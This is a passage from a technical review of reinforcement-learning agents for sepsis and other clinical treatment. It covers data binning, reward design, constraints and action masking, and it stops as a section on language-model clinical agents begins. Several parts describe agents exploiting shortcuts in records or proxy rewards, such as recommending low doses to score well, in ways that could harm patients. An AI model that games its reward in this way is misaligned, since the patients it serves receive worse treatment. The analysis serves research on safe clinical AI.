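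The 80 patients who responded now appear to have received a vasopressor at a pressure of 69, and 90% of them survived. If 88% of stable, untreated patients with that pressure survive, the agent would recommend the drug for stable patients. Its recommendations would be wrong in both situations, even though its reward is correct.

Jeter and colleagues reported an untreated patient with low blood pressure and worried that the agent would also treat patients with normal pressure. A timing error of this kind could cause both faults, even in one-hour windows, because norepinephrine acts within minutes, but their single chart isn't enough to tell whether it did.

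The error is more obvious when the state directly includes the treatment. Luo and colleagues prepared most of their data as the AI Clinician's designers did, but removed a variable for the fluid given in the current four hours because that fluid was part of the treatment the agent had to choose. The York team's requirement for training data concerned which patients to include, so records with either version of the error would have met it.

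### Moving the treatment to the next window

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, paired the measurements from one window with the treatment from the next, so that the state contains only information from before the treatment. If the blood pressure of the 200 patients in the example had already fallen in the previous window, they would all have the same recorded state, and the agent would correctly find 80% survival with the drug and 60% without.

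Pairing the state from one time window with the treatment from the next also has a weakness, which Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured in real records in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal until 08:00 and collapses at 08:10, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 08:20 in response. The state, taken from the window before 08:00, shows normal blood pressure. The collapse falls in the same window as the drug, so it looks like a result of the treatment.

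The team looked for this reversal in MIMIC-IV data from 12,238 intensive care patients who received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which high blood glucose led to a higher insulin rate, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which low glucose led to a reduction, after a median of 8 minutes. Dividing the records into fixed time windows (binning) reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these cases. The problem was already common with one-hour windows and became more common with longer ones, because both events often fall within the same window. If a 14-minute delay starts at a random time, this happens 77% of the time with one-hour windows and 94% of the time with four-hour windows.

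Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, and many windows merged two or more insulin adjustments into one. Merging can make a gradual increase in vasopressor dose look sudden. If a doctor starts at 0.04 and raises the dose to 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.786 over four hours, a dataset that keeps only the highest dose shows a single jump from zero to 0.786. Some of the jumps that the York team counted in the doctors' records may have been gradual increases. An agent could learn from them that large jumps are normal and safe.

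Binning cannot fully explain the York agent's dose jumps, because the agent made them in far more patients than the doctors' binned records showed. Researchers could measure the effect of binning by checking how many of the doctors' jumps remain when they use the original time of each dose change.

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of clinical agents that learned from records between 2016 and 2026. In 43 of them, researchers had converted the data to fixed time intervals. Some of these intervals may have suited the treatment, and the reviewers did not count how many studies matched treatments with the wrong time window. Researchers tested their agents only on historical records in 45 of the studies, and ran a trial in patients in only three.

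### Shorter windows

Lu and colleagues had already found that longer time windows led their agents to recommend more vasopressors. Sun and Tang ran a more controlled comparison of one-, two-, four- and eight-hour windows, using the same 18,377 intensive care stays, training method and reward (+100 for survival and 0 for death) for each. They did not discount rewards in the evaluation, so a policy's estimated value is the predicted percentage of patients who survive, which was 94.1 for the doctors' policy.

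They also tested each agent on records with the other window lengths, so that all four could be compared on the same records. On one-hour records, the estimates were 95.8 for the one-hour agent, 96.3 for the two-hour agent and 93.3 for the eight-hour agent. The four-hour agent scored 97.6, but that estimate is less reliable because it is based on fewer patients. The 95% confidence intervals for the one-hour agent (93.5 to 97.9) and the eight-hour agent (91.6 to 96.4) overlap.

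The one-, two- and four-hour agents scored almost the same on four-hour records, between 94.8 and 95.0. The agents may have been equally good, or the four-hour records may have hidden differences between them. When Sun and Tang used a different method to model the doctors' choices during training, the advantage of shorter windows disappeared. They concluded that the one- and two-hour agents trained with the first method were the best and most stable overall. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from the same type of estimator that rated random doses above the doctors' doses in Luo and colleagues' study.

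### A simulated trial of binning

To test whether binning harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies, with 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children as virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent controlled the rate of an insulin infusion for up to 48 hours, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

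The researchers first trained an agent directly in the simulator and stopped at a version that was competent but imperfect, to play the part of a doctor. Its treatment of 18 patients provided the records. They prepared these records in four ways:

- unprocessed, with the original time between decisions
- interpolated, with a separate decision recorded every ten minutes
- binned into two-hour windows
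- binned into four-hour windows

They then trained three types of agent on each version, one that imitated the simulated doctor and two that used CQL and IQL, methods Luo's team had also tested. They trained each combination 50 times and tested the agents on six patients they had not used in training.

The reward rose when blood glucose was within the healthy range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre and fell when it was outside that range. Treatment ended early, with a penalty of 10,000 points, if glucose dropped below 10 or rose above 600, levels that would threaten a real patient's life.

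When trained on unprocessed records, the CQL and IQL agents did much better than the simulated doctor. Performance was lower with interpolated records, lower still with two-hour windows and worst with four-hour windows. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and some did up to 60% worse than agents trained on unprocessed records. Only agents trained on unprocessed records consistently increased the time spent in the healthy range and reduced the number of treatments that ended early. The imitation agents trained on binned records did especially badly, and nearly all of their treatments ended early because of extreme glucose levels.

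The usual test on historical records did not reveal the harm. For each agent, the team trained another network to predict its performance from records prepared in the same way. The predictions were fairly accurate with unprocessed and interpolated records. With binned records, the predicted scores were 1.5 to 3 times the simulated doctor's score, but the agents' actual scores only matched the doctor's or fell below it. A hospital that relied on these predictions could start a trial of an agent worse than its own doctors.

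The trial changed the timing of decisions as well as the accuracy of the records. Agents trained on four-hour windows had to make decisions every two hours or less. The researchers did not test them with a decision every four hours, so some of the harm may have come from the change of schedule. A sepsis agent that gave advice every four hours might have less of this problem.

Differences in step length also changed the objective slightly, because all the agents had a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward 24 hours away kept 24% of its value with ten-minute steps and 94% with four-hour steps, so the agents trained on four-hour windows were learning to plan much further ahead. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the agents trained on interpolated records did worse than those trained on unprocessed records, even though both had the same discount rate per hour.

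Frost's team acknowledge that the random timing of decisions was unrealistic. Doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse, so the timing contains information about the patient. Insulin also acts far more slowly than norepinephrine, and the size of the effect may differ for vasopressors.

### Why a better reward cannot restore lost information

An agent rewarded only for survival can wrongly credit a treatment for a lucky recovery, an error that *medR* calls "superstitious learning". More records would reduce this problem, because luck averages out over many patients. A timing error affects every record in the same way, so adding records would make the agent more confident in the same mistake.

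Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved a related result for a single treatment decision. After a dataset merges different patient histories into one record, whether researchers can still determine a policy's value depends on the probability ratios that off-policy evaluation uses as weights. If a treatment's ratio differs between the merged histories, even unlimited data may be consistent with several values of the policy.

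For example, suppose a dataset records the same average blood pressure for two equally large groups of patients, one whose pressure stayed steady and one whose pressure collapsed and recovered. Doctors gave a vasopressor to half of each group, and overall, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survived. The drug might have saved all the treated patients in the collapsed group and killed all those in the steady group, while the untreated patients had the opposite outcomes. The effects might also have been reversed. A policy of treating only the collapsed group would save everyone in the first case and no one in the second, but the dataset would be identical in both.

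Real treatments are never this extreme, but the example shows that even the right reward, survival here, cannot solve the problem when the records lack the information needed to pursue it. The remedy is to record the missing distinction. Lee and colleagues give a method for adding a limited number of categories to a dataset. In tests on data from a recommendation system, it typically reduced the uncertainty about differences between policies by 93%. Sepsis records might usefully include whether the pressure was below 65 just before the doctor changed the dose.

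### Why better data cannot supply a missing goal

Accurate timing does not correct a bad reward either. Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose agents harmed patients even though they learned from accurate simulator data.

The reward in Frost and colleagues' trial is also questionable, because it multiplies positive rewards by ten and leaves negative ones unchanged. Under this formula, the agent gains about 51 points for ten minutes at a healthy glucose level of 110 and loses about 10 for ten minutes at a dangerously low level of 50. It can therefore offset 50 minutes at the low level with ten minutes at the healthy one. The unprocessed records would help the agent predict when glucose will fall to 50, but would not increase the penalty for such a fall.

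Faults in the data and the reward can also make each other worse. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded only for the final outcome will exploit any shortcut in the records, including patterns created by data preparation. In the example of the 200 patients, the apparent benefit of withholding the drug is one such shortcut.

A timing error can also distort an otherwise sensible intermediate reward. Suppose an agent earns one point for each unit that average blood pressure rises from one window to the next. A vasopressor raises a patient's pressure from 50 to 75 early in a window, so the average is 69 for that window and 75 for the next. If the records treat the first window as the state before the drug was given, the agent earns only 6 points for a treatment that raised the pressure by 25. The agent may then learn to dose cautiously, and someone who looked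 only at its doses might conclude that the reward gave too little weight to blood pressure.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

No study gives the share of unsafe advice that comes from the reward. Laidlaw's team changed the reward in a simulator and Frost's team changed the data. Both changes produced serious harm, but the sizes are not comparable because the agents learned in different ways and the studies measured performance on different scales. For sepsis, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares several rewards using the same algorithm, network and settings for every policy. This isolates the effect of the reward on one set of records, but cannot show whether the rewards would rank differently if the timing of the records were different.

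Researchers could separate the effects of timing errors from those of reward errors by training four groups of agents in a simulator. Two groups would learn from records with the original timing, one with the true objective as its reward and the other with a proxy. The other two would use the same rewards with binned records. All the agents would need the same algorithm, discount rate per hour and schedule of decisions when treating patients. The researchers would then compare the groups by counting harms directly, such as hours of dangerously low blood pressure and sudden dose changes.

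Suppose agents with the original timing and the true objective leave patients with low pressure for an average of one hour. The average rises to five hours with the proxy alone and to four with binning alone. If the effects of the two faults add up, agents with both should average eight hours. An average of twelve hours would mean that binning gives the agent new ways to exploit the proxy, and that correcting either fault would prevent more harm than it appeared to cause on its own.

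For sepsis, this experiment needs a simulator that models how blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes. A simulator trained on four-hour averages would already contain the timing error under test. Until a suitable simulator exists, researchers who compare rewards on hospital records can at least repeat the comparison with shorter windows and with treatments moved to the next window. If these changes alter which reward appears safer, the comparison has not shown which reward is safer.

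## Learned rewards and hard limits on treatment, 2023–2026

Most sepsis agents learned from a reward that their designers wrote by hand. Adding penalties for unsafe doses removed only some of those doses, and the designers had to guess how large each penalty should be. Between 2023 and 2026, some researchers used clinical targets or proxies in new ways, and others had a program learn the reward or a language model write it. Another group kept the reward unchanged and restricted what the agent could do.

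### A penalty for low blood pressure

The AI Clinician's designers had chosen not to reward blood pressure, because nobody knows the best target for an individual patient. In 2023, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri tested such a reward in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, using 20,496 intensive care stays from the Boston database. One agent earned rewards only for 90-day survival, while another also lost points whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mm Hg. The researchers argued that blood pressure responds fast enough for an agent to judge single treatments, whereas survival reflects the whole sequence of treatments.

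The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the estimated value was 88.64 with the blood-pressure penalty and 86.01 without it, even though the penalty can only subtract points. The difference is small for an estimate from historical records. Luo and colleagues had obtained 86.80 for random doses under a similar survival reward.

For patients with low blood pressure, the agent with the penalty recommended less fluid and more often chose aggressive vasopressor doses. The penalty probably encouraged these doses because a vasopressor is the quickest way to raise blood pressure. The penalty also treats all pressures above 65 alike, so it does not favour a moderate dose that brings the pressure to 70 over a large one that brings it to 100.

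Keeping survival in the reward provides some protection. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) examined the risks of rewarding pain relief alone and found that policies trained on both pain relief and survival were associated with lower mortality. The study warns that earlier agents trained on short-term signals such as arterial pressure may have the same weakness. However, its own evidence is also retrospective.

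### Proxies that only rule treatments out

A falling SOFA score may be too unreliable to identify the best treatment but reliable enough to identify poor ones. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) built a two-stage method on this idea in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*. They used a reward of +100 for 90-day survival and −100 for death, along with four proxies, which were the fall in SOFA and the fall in lactate, each measured over one window and over two.

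In the first stage, a network estimates a separate action value for each of the five rewards. The program draws many random sets of weights, combines the five values under each set, and picks a treatment that scores well. It discards any treatment that it never picks. In the second stage, a new network learns from survival alone and chooses among the remaining treatments:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \arg\max_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q(s',a')\big)$$

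Here Q′ is the target network and Π(s′) is the set of treatments left in the next state. The proxies affect Π but not r, so the agent cannot collect reward by improving a proxy.

This design also makes the exact weights matter less. In a simple sepsis simulator with rewards of +100 for discharge and −100 for death, raising the weight on the proxies from 0.1 to 1 cut an ordinary agent's average return from 2 to −8. The pruning agent's return was stable over a range of weights.

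On the hospital records, stricter pruning gave higher estimated values:

| Pruning strength (β) | Treatments left, of 25 | Doctors' choice still available | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

The doctors' policy had a value of 51.9, compared with 35 ± 21 for the best agent trained by Conservative Q-Learning without pruning. The ± ranges are standard errors over ten random seeds, so even the best pruned agent was less than one standard error above the doctors' policy.

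At the middle setting, pruning mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid. At the strictest setting, the agent could not recommend the doctor's actual treatment in half of all cases. Some of those treatments may have been mistakes, but Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have had information missing from the records.

A faulty proxy can remove a good treatment before the agent considers survival. For example, starting norepinephrine raises a patient's SOFA score, so the SOFA proxies penalize it. In the simulator experiments, each proxy had on average ten times the weight of survival. If the team used the same proportions for the hospital data and did not rescale the rewards, a lasting one-point fall in SOFA would count as much during pruning as a 15-percentage-point increase in survival. The second stage cannot correct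 such an error because the treatment is no longer available.

### Rewards inferred from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the recorded treatments and searches for a reward function that would make them good choices. Nobody has to write the reward, and in principle it can reflect judgements that doctors find hard to put into a formula.

The classical method assumes that the doctors' decisions were close to optimal. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* points out that this is often untrue, because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals follow different protocols and patients vary. In the AI Clinician's data, for example, doctors often left very low blood pressure untreated. A program that assumes these decisions were close to optimal could infer that low blood pressure generally needs no treatment.

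The assumption also makes it hard to improve on the doctors. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare. An agent that appears to outperform doctors in retrospective tests may have learned to make better decisions, or it may be imitating flawed historical practice in a complicated way.

### Preferences from discharge summaries

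A method published in April 2026, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), drops the assumption that doctors acted nearly optimally. Its designers, at the National University of Singapore and its hospital, used a language model to judge how well each patient's stay had gone. They then trained a reward function to give a higher total reward to the stays that the language model had judged better.

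The data came from 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each patient's discharge summary and gave the stay a score:

1. death after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline
2. death after a long or largely irreversible illness
3. survival with severe unresolved complications
4. survival with partial recovery
5. survival with good recovery

It also rated from 0 to 1 how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment.

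The program then compared pairs of patients with different scores. It used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numbers. If τ_i and τ_j are two patients' recorded stays, the probability that i's stay is the better one is:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}, \qquad R(\tau_i) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

R is the sum of the rewards over all of a patient's windows. If two stays have totals of 3 and 1, the model gives the first an 88% chance of being better. Training adjusts the reward function r so that the stay with the higher score also has the higher total. Each pair's weight is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. With ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, a pair scored 5 and 2 has a weight of 2.16, and a pair scored 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72.

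Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, compared with 74% for two clinicians. Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 among the clinicians.

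These figures are good evidence that the model interprets summaries much as clinicians do. But the clinicians read the same summaries, so the test could not detect anything the summaries leave out.

### Fewer drugs or better treatment?

To compare rewards, the CN-PR team measured how far each patient's actual doses were from each agent's advice, and related that distance to the patient's outcome. They adjusted for age, illness severity at the start and other factors. The table gives the change in outcome for each standard deviation of extra distance:

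| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate reward | Survival reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death in hospital | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| Days alive without organ support, of the first 7 | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock ended | +7.8 | +5.4 | +5.1 | −4.2 |

Agreement with each of the three trained agents had almost the same association with mortality, but patients whose treatment was closer to the CN-PR agent's advice came off organ support sooner. Agreement with CN-PR also had the strongest associations with both recovery measures in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the team had to retrain the reward and the agents with fewer variables.

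The recovery measures partly depend on treatment, because a patient receiving a vasopressor counts as still in shock and not free of organ support. The CN-PR agent favoured minimal treatment for less severely ill patients and selective use of vasopressors for the sickest. The treatment of patients who received more vasopressor was therefore likely to differ more from its advice, and the definitions automatically gave these patients fewer support-free days and longer shock. An agent could do well on both measures simply by recommending low doses.

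The random policy's result supports this concern. Patients whose doses were further from the random policy's came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, an association nearly as large as the survival agent's but in the opposite direction. A better check would add a policy of giving no drugs. Gottesman and colleagues used one in 2018 to show that matching low doses can look like good treatment.

Confounding may also have affected the learned reward. Sicker patients receive more drugs and have worse stays, so a reward learned from the quality of stays may penalise the drugs. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the CN-PR reward consistently penalised higher doses. The penalty may be medically sound, or it may reflect a difference in severity that the state does not capture.

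### What the language model's scores leave out

A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay in retrospect, so the agent has to learn from a single score of 1 to 5 for up to 18 dosing decisions. If a patient had a sudden dose change, a brief disturbance of heart rhythm and then a full recovery, the summary may not mention the dose change, and the stay could still score 5.

The reward function could not reliably detect a sudden increase in vasopressor dose, even if a summary attributed a patient's stroke to one, because its inputs omit the dose the patient was already receiving. The inputs to Raghu and colleagues' agent omit it too.

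The scores stop at discharge, so they do not cover death or disability in the following months. They also largely leave out the patient's wishes. The instructions tell the model to favour a score of 3 for patients who leave for hospice care, even if they wanted comfort. The instructions also rank an abrupt death below a long, expected one, which is a judgement about values as well as treatment quality.

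Doctors write the summaries and may describe their own mistakes less fully than the patient's illness. The designers acknowledge that biases in documentation or in the language model could carry over into the reward.

### medR and rewards written by a language model

*medR*, published in February 2026, asks a language model to write the reward function as computer code. The model first receives statistics on each measurement, including how often it is missing and how it relates to mortality. It chooses the important measurements in repeated runs, and clinicians check the ones that it selects most often. It then writes several candidate functions with this structure:

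$$R = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t)\big] - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

$$\Phi(s_t,t) = \delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\, S_f(v_{t,f})\, U_f(\Delta t_{t,f})$$

The potential Φ measures the patient's health. The reward has three components. "Survival" is the score S_f, which is higher when measurement f is closer to normal. "Confidence" is the weight U_f, which shrinks as the measurement gets older, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current state. "Competence" is the cost C of the treatment, which makes the agent prefer the gentler of two treatments with the same effect. The weight ω_f reflects the importance of measurement f, and δ(t) declines over the stay to discourage long stays.

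Before training an agent, the program checks each candidate on the doctors' records. It measures three correlations between a patient's total reward and:

- survival and a stable SOFA score
- recent rather than old measurements
- improvement in health after subtracting a cost for the dose

It discards any candidate that another one beats on all three checks. It then chooses the remaining candidate whose scores are closest to the best possible scores on all three.

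Checking a reward before training improves on choosing coefficients by trial and error, but these checks have gaps. The formula for a stable SOFA score, as printed, counts the time a patient stays near the starting score, so a patient whose score falls from 10 to 2 does worse on this part than one who stays at 10. The checks also use only treatments that doctors gave. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a reward can correlate well with the true goal under normal practice and still fail once an agent maximises it.

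The declining factor δ(t) may also weaken the incentive to help the patient recover. As with other potential-based rewards, intermediate gains and losses cancel, leaving only the first and last potentials. Suppose a patient's health score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after one step and stays there, while δ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. The potentials are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so without discounting the total reward is −0.4. For a patient who stays at 0.4, the potentials are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the total is again −0.4. Recovery adds nothing to the total, but the treatment cost still applies, so the agent would do best by giving no treatment. If δ stays above 0, the final state still counts, but less.

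For 7,501 sepsis patients, the estimated values were −54.50 for the doctors, −45.34 for an agent with a survival reward, −13.12 for one with a SOFA reward and −12.37 for medR. The confidence ranges of the last two overlap. On dialysis, medR scored −34.73 and the agent with the survival reward scored −34.95.

To compare all the policies on one scale, the team scored them with a reward function from a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. This avoids scoring each agent by its own reward, but a high score means that the policy meets another language model's criteria for good treatment, and the two models may make the same mistakes. A count of dangerous doses would have been more informative about safety.

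medR also had a language model assign rewards directly to individual steps in a patient's record, and concluded that language models are poor at working out which step deserves the credit. CN-PR avoids this by having its language model score only the whole stay, leaving the reward network to divide the credit among the steps. But the network faces the same difficulty, and nobody compared its division of credit with clinicians' judgement.

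### A limit on average harm

Constrained optimisation leaves harm out of the reward and instead keeps a separate constraint cost below a set limit. Because that cost is hard to write by hand, Fang and colleagues tried to learn it from doctors' records. They trained a model to imitate the records, used it to generate courses of treatment with unrealistically high target rewards, and labelled those courses as violations. A second network learned to assign low costs to the doctors' treatments and high costs to the generated ones. It used the patient's history, so the same dose could have different costs for different patients.

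The table compares the learned cost with a hand-written one. The unconstrained agent used a different algorithm, DDPG, from an earlier sepsis study. Doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

| | Doctors | Unconstrained agent | Hand-written cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose recommended | – | – | 0 | 0.11 |

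With the hand-written cost, the agent recommended no dangerous doses because it never recommended a vasopressor. With the learned cost, it did recommend vasopressors, but its maximum dose of 0.11 is near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that Fang and colleagues call typical. An agent that never exceeds 0.11 would undertreat many patients in severe shock, and a count of excessive doses does not measure undertreatment.

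Another of their results conflicts with that maximum. They report a typical difference of 1.13 between the agent's vasopressor doses and the doctors', compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving no drugs. An agent whose doses never exceed 0.11 could differ from the doctors by at most 0.43 on this measure. The two results may come from differently prepared data.

The learned cost may also partly measure how ill patients are. It rose with SOFA, lactate and mortality, and the team took the link with mortality as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But very sick patients have high SOFA scores and often die even when every decision is right.

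### Why an average can hide a severe violation

Suppose designers allow an average of 0.1 dangerous windows per patient. One policy gives 10 patients in every 100 a single dangerous window. Another gives one patient ten in a row and the other 99 none. Both meet the limit exactly, but the second may kill the patient. Unless the cost rises steeply with repeated or severe harm, training favors whichever policy earns the higher reward.

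Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in MedGym, their sepsis simulator. They trained agents with the multiplier method for constrained problems and tested them on 70 simulated patients. One agent, trained for the patient population as a whole, kept lactate below the safety threshold of 4 millimoles per litre for an average of 89% of the time, with a standard deviation between patients of 29 percentage points. Since no patient can be safe for more than 100% of the time, a spread this wide requires that most patients were safe almost throughout and about one in ten was almost never safe.

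Training a separate agent for each patient raised the average to 97% and cut the standard deviation to 13. In a second simulator, for patients with acute low blood pressure, individual agents that could also choose when to intervene kept pressure at 65 or above for 96% of the time (standard deviation 3), compared with 54% (standard deviation 39) for the population-wide version. Some of the harm therefore came from using one policy for patients who respond differently. A hospital could not easily use this approach, because Wang and colleagues built each patient's simulator from that patient's full record, which does not exist when treatment starts. They also tested only ten patients with low blood pressure.

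Designers could limit the probability of a severe event instead of the average cost, but they would need a lot of data to check that the agent stayed within the limit. Even if none of 3,000 patients had such an event, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

### Removing actions from the menu

Action masking prevents an agent from choosing specified actions. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) uses it to stop agents from sending very ill patients to wards without resuscitation equipment. If π(a|o) is the probability of choosing action a after observation o, the masked policy is:

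$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a|o) = \frac{\pi(a|o)\, I(a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|o)\, I(a')}$$

The mask I(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Suppose a sepsis agent would choose the top vasopressor dose with probability 0.5, a moderate dose with 0.3 and no drug with 0.2. If the mask excludes the top dose, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value would pick the highest-valued permitted treatment.

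The mask should apply during training as well as in use. Otherwise the estimates include benefits from treatments the agent can never give. An agent might let a patient's blood pressure drift down because its estimates include a large corrective dose four hours later, which the mask then blocks. The pruning formula of Shirali and colleagues avoids this by using only permitted treatments in the target.

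Masking can also make training easier. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which agents learned more efficiently with masks than with penalties, and the advantage grew with the number of actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) found the greatest benefit early in training, because the agent did not have to learn the basic rules first. It also found that overly strict masks lowered performance by blocking the best policy. None of these experiments involved treating patients.

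A mask does not help an agent choose among the permitted actions. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) combined masks with penalties in an agent for American care teams. The agent chose among nine kinds of support, such as help with housing, food or a chronic condition. Their model predicted that following the agent's advice would cut the rate of emergency visits and hospital admissions from 58% to 46%. Yet the agent recommended mental health support in 4% of cases, compared with 34% in practice, and food assistance in 1%, compared with 9%. The masks permitted all of these choices, so their quality depended on the reward and the data. The researchers, who worked for a care company, did not test the masks separately from the penalties.

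### Penalties that an agent can outweigh and rules that cannot bend

Zhao objects to large negative rewards because an agent can incur the penalty to obtain a larger gain. This objection applies to the modified AI Clinician, which uses a 30-point penalty.

In principle, designers could prevent this by making the penalty larger than the whole range of the reward. With rewards of +100 and −100, no gain in survival could offset a penalty of more than 200 points. But when the same state includes both safe and unsafe cases, a penalty that large can also push the agent away from useful treatments. A safety term can shift treatment far in the other direction, as when a hand-written cost made Fang and colleagues' agent avoid vasopressors altogether.

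A mask blocks an action outright, so the agent cannot take it however large the estimated gain. This is a weakness when patients differ. Fang and colleagues object that simply cutting off doses above a threshold ignores how much an individual patient can tolerate. For example, a rule against increases of more than 0.5 might protect a stable patient from a stroke but delay treatment for one whose arterial pressure has fallen to 40.

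Designers can write conditions into the rule, for example by blocking a large increase only when arterial pressure is above 65. But each exception works only if someone foresaw the situation and the records contain the necessary information. A sharp threshold also has no effect on cases that fall just short of it, as with the York team's limit of 0.75.

The case for a strict rule is stronger when the agent only advises, because a mask then removes only a recommendation and the doctor can still give the dose. But the agent should not silently present its second choice, because the doctor might mistake a moderate dose for the agent's preferred treatment in an emergency. It would be safer to show that the agent has no recommendation and ask for a senior review. Zhao proposes something similar for uncertain cases, in which the system could defer, collect more information or refer the decision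 to a person.

Different safeguards can also cover different dangers. Yan and colleagues combine physiological limits with a "guardian" that checks whether the training data contain enough similar cases to support a treatment. If only a handful of patients received a dose and happened to survive, the guardian could stop the agent from recommending it. Like Conservative Q-Learning, it would not stop a dangerous decision that doctors make often, so the physiological limits have to prevent those decisions. A mask is the best of these options for the clearest and most immediate dangers, but risks that depend on the patient's response need a more flexible safeguard that a doctor can overrule.

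### Testing how much the reward matters

Each of these methods still depends on its designers' judgement, whether in choosing the proxies that prune treatments, instructing a language model, defining a cost or setting the conditions of a mask. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning and calls for researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right.

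In September 2026, Zhao asked that every study treat reward sensitivity as a primary analysis. Researchers would change the reward's weights, time horizon or outcome definition and check whether the agent's advice changes. If small changes produce very different policies, Zhao writes, the study has "discovered a specification problem" and has not identified the best policy.

Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study. It would list every part of the reward with its size and timing, every hard and soft constraint, and the people who helped choose them. If the study uses a proxy, the card would give the evidence linking the proxy to patient benefit. For rewards from language models, Zhao wants a traceable path from what people asked for to the resulting reward term and the agent's behaviour. CN-PR's designers published their full scoring instructions, so readers can inspect part of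 that path.

Changing the reward weights cannot reveal a missing term. For example, doubling the weight on lactate will not show that the reward lacks a penalty for sudden dose changes. Researchers therefore also need to list hazards and count how often each version of the agent's advice would create them. These counts come directly from the recommendations, so they do not depend on uncertain estimates of survival.

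## Language-model clinical agents trained on final outcomes, 2025–2026

Unlike a sepsis agent, which receives the same list of measurements in every time window, a language model that interviews a patient starts with little more than a complaint, such as chest pain. It has to choose each question, decide when it knows enough, and then recommend an action, so it can miss a danger because of a question it never asked. Most sepsis agents learned from old records, but these models practise on simulated patients, where they can try shortcuts and repeat the ones that earn reward.

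### One score for a whole conversation

Many of these agents learn through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *MedDDC-Eval*, describe a typical version. The model holds eight separate conversations with the same simulated patient, each lasting up to seven turns. A program gives each conversation a reward R and compares it with the rest of the group:

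$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

A_i is the *advantage* of conversation i. Training makes everything the model wrote in that conversation more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Unlike Q-learning, the method does not estimate the value of each step, so it reinforces a pointless question in a successful conversation as much as the question that revealed the illness.

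### Three simulated tasks

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested what such an agent learns when its reward depends only on the final action and the number of questions. They trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks:

| Task | Decision | Findings it can ask about | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
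| Refill triage | Whether to renew a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 12 | 5 |
| Diagnostics | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Titration | How much blood thinner to give, given the risks of clots and bleeding | 6 | 3 |

Each question reveals whether one finding is present or absent. When the agent commits to an action, it receives:

$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

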